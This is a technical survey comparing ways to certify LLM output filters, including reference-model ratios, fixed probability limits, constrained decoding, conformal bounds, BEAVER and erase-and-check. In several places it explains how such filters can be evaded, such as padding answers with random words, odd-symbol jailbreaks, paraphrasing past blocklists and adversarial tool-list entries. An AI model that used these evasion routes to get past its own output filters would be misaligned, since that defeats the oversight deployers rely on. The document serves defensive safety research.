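The compute figures for VALID and PRISM are estimates from parameter counts, assuming an 8-billion-parameter main model. Neither certification paper reports measured compute use. With a larger main model, the same reference model would add a smaller share of compute. VALID's reference model would be only 0.3% of the size of a 70-billion-parameter main model, although it might not work as well for that model's answers.

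The difference in delay is clearer. Cunningham and colleagues check tokens in batches during generation, so users can read an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas VALID makes them wait until the answer is complete.

A deployer can combine a certified filter with an uncertified classifier. The classifier can reject answers that the filter accepts without weakening the bound, because extra rejections don't affect the proof. With one draw, the combined false rejection rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates. If PRISM-GA rejects 3.1% of good answers and the classifier would reject 0.4%, the combined system rejects at most 3.5%.

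## Can a certificate be had without a second model?

There are several ways to get a certificate without a second model, but they certify very different things. If a deployer can write the permitted answers as a formal grammar, the main model alone is enough to give every other answer zero probability. Free-text medical advice has no such grammar. The most promising option there is to add a small set of trained weights to the main model so that it can serve as its own reference, but nobody seems to have published a test of a certified filter built this way. The other options either certify something nearly trivial or stop applying when an attacker chooses the prompts.

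### A fixed limit on the main model's probability

The simplest replacement for the reference model is a constant. The filter accepts an answer only if

$$L(y|x) \le \varepsilon$$

The proof needs a score that doesn't depend on the prompt, and a constant meets that condition. With $T$ draws, $M(y|x) \le T \cdot \varepsilon$ for every prompt and every answer. This bound is better than VALID's certificate in one respect, because it covers every possible text, including forbidden answers that nobody has scored, so the deployer doesn't need a test set.

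The filter is still nearly useless for keeping a chatbot on topic. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ and one draw, an answer passes if its total surprisal is at least 29.9 bits. The jailbroken model from the earlier example writes 100-token tax-fraud plans at 1 bit per token, so every plan has a total surprisal of 100 bits and passes. The filter also rejects any short answer, on any subject, to which the model assigns a fairly high probability.

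| Average surprisal per token | Shortest answer accepted at $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | 15 tokens |
| 1 bit | 30 tokens |
| 0.5 bits | 60 tokens |
| 0.1 bits | 299 tokens |

If a patient asked whether it is safe to take two medicines together, the filter would probably never let through a short, confident "No". At temperature 0, every answer the model produces has a probability of 1, so the filter rejects everything.

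The rule does stop plain copying. If a user pastes in a plan after "Repeat after me:" and the model copies it with 82% probability, the filter rejects the copy. This could help protect a password or a page of a novel that the model has memorised. However, the limit applies to the whole answer, so a user could add the missing 30 bits by asking for a few random words first.

A deployer could scale the limit with length by accepting an answer only if its average surprisal is at least $s$ bits per token. The certificate is then $T \cdot 2^{-sN}$, which is about $10^{-9}$ for $s = 0.3$, 100 tokens and one draw. Long answers no longer pass automatically, but the filter still measures how predictable a text is, which is a poor guide to its subject. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested a summarisation model trained on one news collection.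 The model's perplexity (a measure of average surprisal per token) on that collection overlapped heavily with its perplexity on other news, forum posts and dialogues. Perplexity was even lower on one of the other news collections than on the model's own.

### The main model as its own reference

The main model can supply $G(y)$ itself, provided that nothing from the user reaches it during scoring except the answer. It could score the answer with no prompt at all, or after a fixed prompt such as "Answer a patient's question about health". It could also score the answer with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on permitted answers, which the system switches on for scoring and off for answering. With a fixed prompt $x_0$, the theorem becomes

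$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot L(y|x_0)$$

and the proof is unchanged, because the user has no control over $x_0$.

This spares the deployer from training and maintaining a separate model, but it takes more compute to run. The main model has to process every finished answer a second time, which for Llama-3-8B takes about 43 times as much compute as scoring with VALID's medical reference.

#### Scoring without a prompt, or with a fixed one

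If the second model is replaced by the same model run without the prompt, the log ratio measures how much the user's prompt raised the probability of the answer. A question about asthma may raise the probability of asthma advice about as much as a request for tax fraud raises the probability of a plan. Suppose both answers average 3 bits per token without a prompt and 1 bit after the matching prompt. The log ratio is then 2 bits per token for both, so any threshold that accepts the advice also accepts the plan. At $k = 2$, the filter accepts every such plan, even though each 100-token plan has a certificate of $2^{-100}$.

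In the PRISM experiments, the untuned LLaMA reference model sorted answers worse than guessing would, which is another reason for doubt. This evidence is indirect because the reference model was smaller than the model that wrote the answers.

A fixed medical prompt should make the start of a tax-fraud plan less likely. But the model also reads the plan's earlier words, which reveal the subject after a sentence or two. Suppose the change of subject adds 20 bits to the plan's log ratio at the start, and the model then predicts the rest as well as it would without the medical prompt. That adds 2 bits per token to a 10-token plan, but only 0.1 bits per token to a 200-token plan. Long, detailed plans would then be the hardest to separate from good answers. Finding out how long a fixed prompt's effect lasts in a real model would require measurements.

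#### Scoring with an adapter

Training can change the probability of every token, so an adapter doesn't have to rely on the start of the answer. The closest evidence comes from *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which divides the probability of a text under a general model by its probability under the same model after fine-tuning on the permitted subject. This is VALID's ratio, except that neither model sees a prompt.

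The permitted texts were newsgroup posts from 20NG. The foreign texts came from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and RTE (a test of whether one sentence follows from another). With Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio had an AUC between 0.995 and 1.000 on all three.

The general model's probability alone, which is close to what a constant filter tests, had an AUC of about 0.01 on SST-2 and 0.76 on IMDB. Because these values are on opposite sides of 0.5, a cut-off in either direction would do worse than guessing on one of the two sets. The values probably differ because SST-2's texts are short and IMDB's are long.

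These results are encouraging for an adapter, but the test was easy. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that such distant subjects are easier to detect, and an older method that doesn't use the ratio scored at least 0.99 on the same sets. The texts also came from datasets rather than from the main model, and the paper computes no bounds.

They also tested a question-answering system for mathematics. For some short questions, they detected subjects other than mathematics more reliably by scoring the question together with the model's answer. A certified filter can't do this, because the user could raise the bound if the reference score included the question.

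PRISM's references also suggest that a certificate can be had without a second model, because each is a frozen general model with a small number of trained weights. Training the same kind of weights on the main model would remove the need for a separate one, and might work better, since Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report that the ratio improves with model size. The training would still need both permitted and forbidden answers.

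Self-reference may be more vulnerable than a separate model to the odd-symbol attack described earlier. Because the reference is largely the same model as the main one, symbols that jailbreak the main model may also make the forbidden text more probable under the reference, which would greatly loosen the bound.

### Blocklists and formal grammars

A blocklist of exact texts certifies that the probability of returning any listed text is zero, but it certifies nothing about paraphrases. It takes almost no time to check and rejects almost no good answers. A list of banned words covers more texts. If the filter rejects every answer that contains "tax", the probability of returning any such answer is exactly zero for every prompt, which is a true event bound. But the set of answers containing "tax" differs from the set the deployer wants to block. A tax-fraud plan can pass the filter by referring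 to "what you owe the government", while the harmless sentence "Climbing stairs can tax a weak heart" would be rejected.

Constrained decoding instead specifies what the model may write. The deployer supplies a formal grammar, a precise set of rules for building permitted texts. At each step, the system masks tokens by setting their probability to zero, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) defines the mask as removing all tokens that provably lead outside the grammar.

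This gives a stronger guarantee than any reference model does. The probability of returning anything outside the grammar is zero for every prompt and at every temperature. But the grammar has to be fixed in advance. In some systems a model predicts the grammar from the prompt, so a user could influence what it permits.

A health service could use a grammar for booking appointments, for choosing one of 500 approved leaflets, or for writing a dose as a number within a safe range followed by a unit. It couldn't use one for open-ended advice, because nobody can write a grammar that allows all sound medical advice and no tax advice. If the grammar includes a free-text field, the model can write a tax-fraud plan in that field.

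#### How masking changes the answers

Constrained decoding doesn't reject finished answers, so it has no false rejections in the usual sense, but it changes how often the model gives each permitted answer. Suppose a grammar permits only "Take paracetamol" and "See a doctor". Without the grammar, the model starts with "Take" 90% of the time and "See a doctor" the other 10%. After "Take", it continues with "ibuprofen" 99% of the time and "paracetamol" 1% of the time. Constrained decoding blocks "ibuprofen", so "Take paracetamol" rises from 0.9% of answers to 90%, while "See a doctor" stays at 10%.

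| Answer | Unconstrained | Drawing again until an answer is permitted | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take ibuprofen (not permitted) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Take paracetamol | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| See a doctor | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

Masking turns the model's least likely answer into its usual one, because the model has already generated "Take" and cannot change it when it reaches the word that the grammar forbids.

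*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule. Let $\alpha_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$. Masking divides by $\alpha_t$ at each step, so a permitted answer ends up with probability

$$\frac{L(y|x)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

The distortion is large when $\alpha_t$ is small, and it accumulates across steps. In the example, $\alpha_t$ is 1 for the first word and 0.01 for the second, which raises 0.9% to 90%.

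*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that an exact correction would require the probability that each unfinished text will end up valid, which is intractable to compute because it means summing over every possible continuation. The paper also reports that constrained models, especially small ones, sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. *AdapTrack* (2025) reduces the distortion by letting the model go back and choose again, depending on how much probability the mask has removed.

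Researchers disagree about whether masking makes answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) cites several recent papers that report a significant loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks, but offers a proof that masking does no harm when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. The formula above is consistent with that claim. Since $\alpha_t$ is never more than 1, masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the grammar permits it.

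However, this is the wrong comparison for a health service. Without masking, a system that checks the finished answer could reject "Take ibuprofen" and abstain, whereas with masking it confidently tells the patient to take paracetamol. Accuracy hasn't fallen, but the system gives more wrong answers and abstains less often.

#### How much masking slows the model

The slowdown varies widely. *Pre$^3$* (2025) measured XGrammar, a widely used masking tool, with Llama-3-8B on two data-centre chips. With 512 answers in progress at once, masking raised latency by about 60%, from 92 to 148 milliseconds. (The paper reports 37.5%, which is the difference as a share of the slower figure.) The slowdown grows with the number of simultaneous answers because some of the grammar checks can't run in parallel.

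*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) tested a harder task, filling several gaps in a piece of code. The median overhead was 125%, ranging from 320% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters to 20% for one with 33 billion. Larger models take longer to produce each token, so the grammar check is a smaller share of the total time. For diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several passes, the average overhead was 30%.

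Preparing the grammar also takes time, which matters when the grammar changes often. Blocking set phrases is simpler but still adds overhead. Existing systems that store the valid outputs in a search tree have to send each new token to a separate processor for the lookup, according to *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025).

### Certificates from labelled test prompts

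A deployer can also get a statistical bound on the system's failure rate by testing it on random prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws $n$ of them independently, runs the system on each and counts the failures. The tester then uses the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact binomial calculation, to turn the count into a limit on the true failure rate.

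For an upper limit with 95% confidence, the calculation finds the failure rate $p$ at which seeing so few failures would have a probability of only 5%. If there were $c$ failures in $n$ tests, $p$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{c} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

With no failures, this reduces to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p$ is about $3/n$. Zero failures in 3,000 tests therefore give an upper limit of 0.1%. To reach a limit of $10^{-9}$, the deployer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, which would take nine and a half years at ten requests per second.

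Conformal risk control is a related method that chooses the filter's threshold as well as bounding its failures. The deployer runs the system on $n$ labelled prompts, called the calibration set, and picks the most lenient threshold for which

$$\frac{c + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $c$ is the number of failures at that threshold and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable failure rate. If the next request comes from the same source as the calibration set, it then fails with a probability of at most $\alpha$. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, whereas the binomial limit holds with 95% confidence for the set that the deployer actually drew. With no failures, a target of 0.1% needs 999 prompts and a target of $10^{-9}$ needs about a billion.

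Both methods can certify the rate of forbidden answers in any wording, which VALID can't do at useful thresholds. They need no reference model and no access to probabilities. But somebody has to label the answers, and a billion labels would have to come from an automatic judge, which is again a second model and makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) handles those mistakes by comparing the number of failures the judge flags with a cut-off that allows for the judge's errors.

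#### What an average leaves out

Like the guarantee for judge models described earlier, these certificates hold only for a fixed mix of prompts. A jailbreak that always works might make up only one in 100,000 test prompts. An attacker who finds it could send nothing else and succeed every time, even though the certified rate of 0.1% would still be correct for the original mix. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its own certificates, which a change of users or judge can also invalidate.

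Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) show the size of the effect in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. They tested systems that choose a software tool for each request from a public list, to which outsiders can add misleading entries. For the attacks, they kept the systems and statistics the same and changed only the source of the inputs. A language model wrote new entries in each round after seeing which tool the system had just picked. With 1,000 trials, the upper limit on the rate of correct choices fell to about 20% for the two strongest attacks, far below the lower limit on the original list.

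An average can also hide a bad result for one group of ordinary users. In *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval*, Manoharan (2026) found that 1% of search results came from the wrong subject for the best subject and 63% for the worst. With a conformal guarantee on the average, results for the worst subject missed the target in all 1,000 repeated calibrations. Manoharan's alternative sets a separate target for each subject and returns nothing when it can't meet that target.

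A deployer also cannot simply reuse a threshold on a new kind of question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied them to another. For two of the models, the system accepted no answers. Labelled examples from the new source were needed.

#### How many good answers are lost

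*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) certified a system that uses the main model's own signals to decide when to abstain. It set separate limits on how often the system answered unanswerable questions (15%) and how often it answered answerable ones wrongly (50%), each with 90% confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, a two-threshold rule using the model's confidence and a signal from its internal activations met both limits and kept 75% of the correct answers. A single threshold on the model's confidence kept only 31%.

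Real users' questions with false premises were harder. Four of the five models met a 15% limit on answering such questions, but they accepted only 9% to 25% of sound questions. The fifth model answered 8 of the 77 false-premise questions in the certification set, or about 10%. With so few examples, the upper bound on its true rate was 18%, so it could not be certified.

These limits are many orders of magnitude looser than $10^{-9}$. They also concern whether a question has an answer, not whether it is about medicine. Still, they show that a model's own internal signals can support a statistical certificate with almost no extra computation per request.

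### Verifying one prompt at a time

Sampling uses only the model's outputs, but a deployer who runs the model can also read its probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to bound the probability that the answer to a given prompt obeys a rule. The rule can be any program that always returns the same result for the same answer.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, one token at a time, always extending the most probable unfinished text. It checks each complete answer against the rule. The total probability of 1 is always split among answers that obey the rule, answers that break it, and unfinished texts. If these have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true probability of breaking the rule must lie between 0.3 and 0.4. This range is certain, unlike a confidence interval, and it narrows as the tree grows.

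Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts per task, with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if the model broke the rule more than 10% of the time, and safe otherwise.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / unresolved | Toxic text: risky / safe / unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
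| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxic text, the number of prompts BEAVER certified as risky was 7.6 times the number certified by a method that samples answers and adds up their probabilities, so BEAVER is good at proving that a model is unsafe. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim and steers the model towards harmful text to find a rigorous lower limit on the probability of harm. Plain sampling usually finds no harmful text and so gives a limit of zero. A lower limit can prove that a model is unsafe, but it cannot prove that a model is safe.

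BEAVER can prove safety, but only when the allowed probability of an unsafe answer is fairly high. The experiments capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens and still took about two minutes per prompt on the two tasks in the table. If a model chose between two equally likely tokens at each step, it would have about a billion possible 30-token answers, and proving a limit of $10^{-9}$ would mean checking nearly all of them. That would take about a billion model runs for one prompt, while the experiments allowed at most 2,500. A 100-token answer would require around $10^{30}$ runs.

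The result also does not extend to other prompts, although a tester can combine it with the binomial method to cover a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues did this when testing whether five models could leak real email addresses. For each model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile prompts in their distribution were risky.

The toxicity rule was a classifier called Detoxify, so those results concern what Detoxify would flag. A rule for "not about medicine" would almost certainly need a classifier too. BEAVER can remove the uncertainty about what the model will write, but it needs a separate rule to judge which texts are acceptable.

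### Certified prompt checks and verified classifiers

Two other kinds of guarantee concern the classifier itself. One is erase-and-check, a certified check on prompts. A safety classifier examines the prompt and many shortened versions of it, each with some tokens removed, and the system refuses if any version looks harmful. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the system catches the attack whenever the classifier would have caught the original.

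This takes 21 checks if the attacker can add tokens only at the end. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number grows quickly. For example, removing up to three tokens from a 50-token prompt gives nearly 21,000 versions to check. More checks also give a harmless prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't help if the classifier misses the original prompt, or if the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it.

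In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify classifiers mathematically. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, recorded the internal numbers just before its final decision, and drew a box around them. The classifier's last step is a weighted sum, so they could calculate the exact lowest score in the box. If that score were above the threshold, the classifier would flag everything in the box.

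Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and no box passed for any of them. This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because a box includes a lot of empty space and they can't turn a point in it back into a text. They also modelled the toxic texts as overlapping bell curves and, at the threshold that sorted texts best, certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

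Even a perfect result would apply only to the classifier's last step. The proof doesn't cover how the classifier turns text into internal numbers, so an attacker could write a harmful text whose numbers fall outside the region.

The table compares the options, with $G(y)$ standing for the main model's own score where it acts as the reference.

| Method | What it certifies | Good answers lost | Cost |
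|---|---|---|---|
| Constant limit $\varepsilon$ | Each exact text at $T \cdot \varepsilon$, on any subject | At $10^{-9}$, every answer under 30 bits | Almost none |
| Main model as reference, with no prompt or a fixed one | Each exact text at $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$ | Untested, with poor separation likely | A second pass over each answer |
| Main model as reference, with an adapter | The same bound | Untested, with better separation likely | A second pass, plus training |
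| Blocklist | Zero for listed texts, or for any text with a listed word | Few for exact texts, more for words | Almost none |
| Constrained decoding | Zero for everything outside the grammar | None, but masking can distort answers | 60% more latency in one heavy-load test |
| Statistical certificate | Average failure rate for a fixed mix of prompts | 25% of correct answers in one test with loose limits | About 3,000 labelled tests for 0.1% |
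| BEAVER | Probability of breaking a rule, for one prompt and a short answer | None, because it tests the model and filters nothing | About two minutes per prompt |
| Erase-and-check | Detection of a known kind of harmful prompt despite limited additions | Harmless prompts with any suspicious shortened version | One classifier run per version |
| Verified classifier | The classifier's last step, near known examples | Depends on the classifier's threshold | Little beyond the classifier itself |
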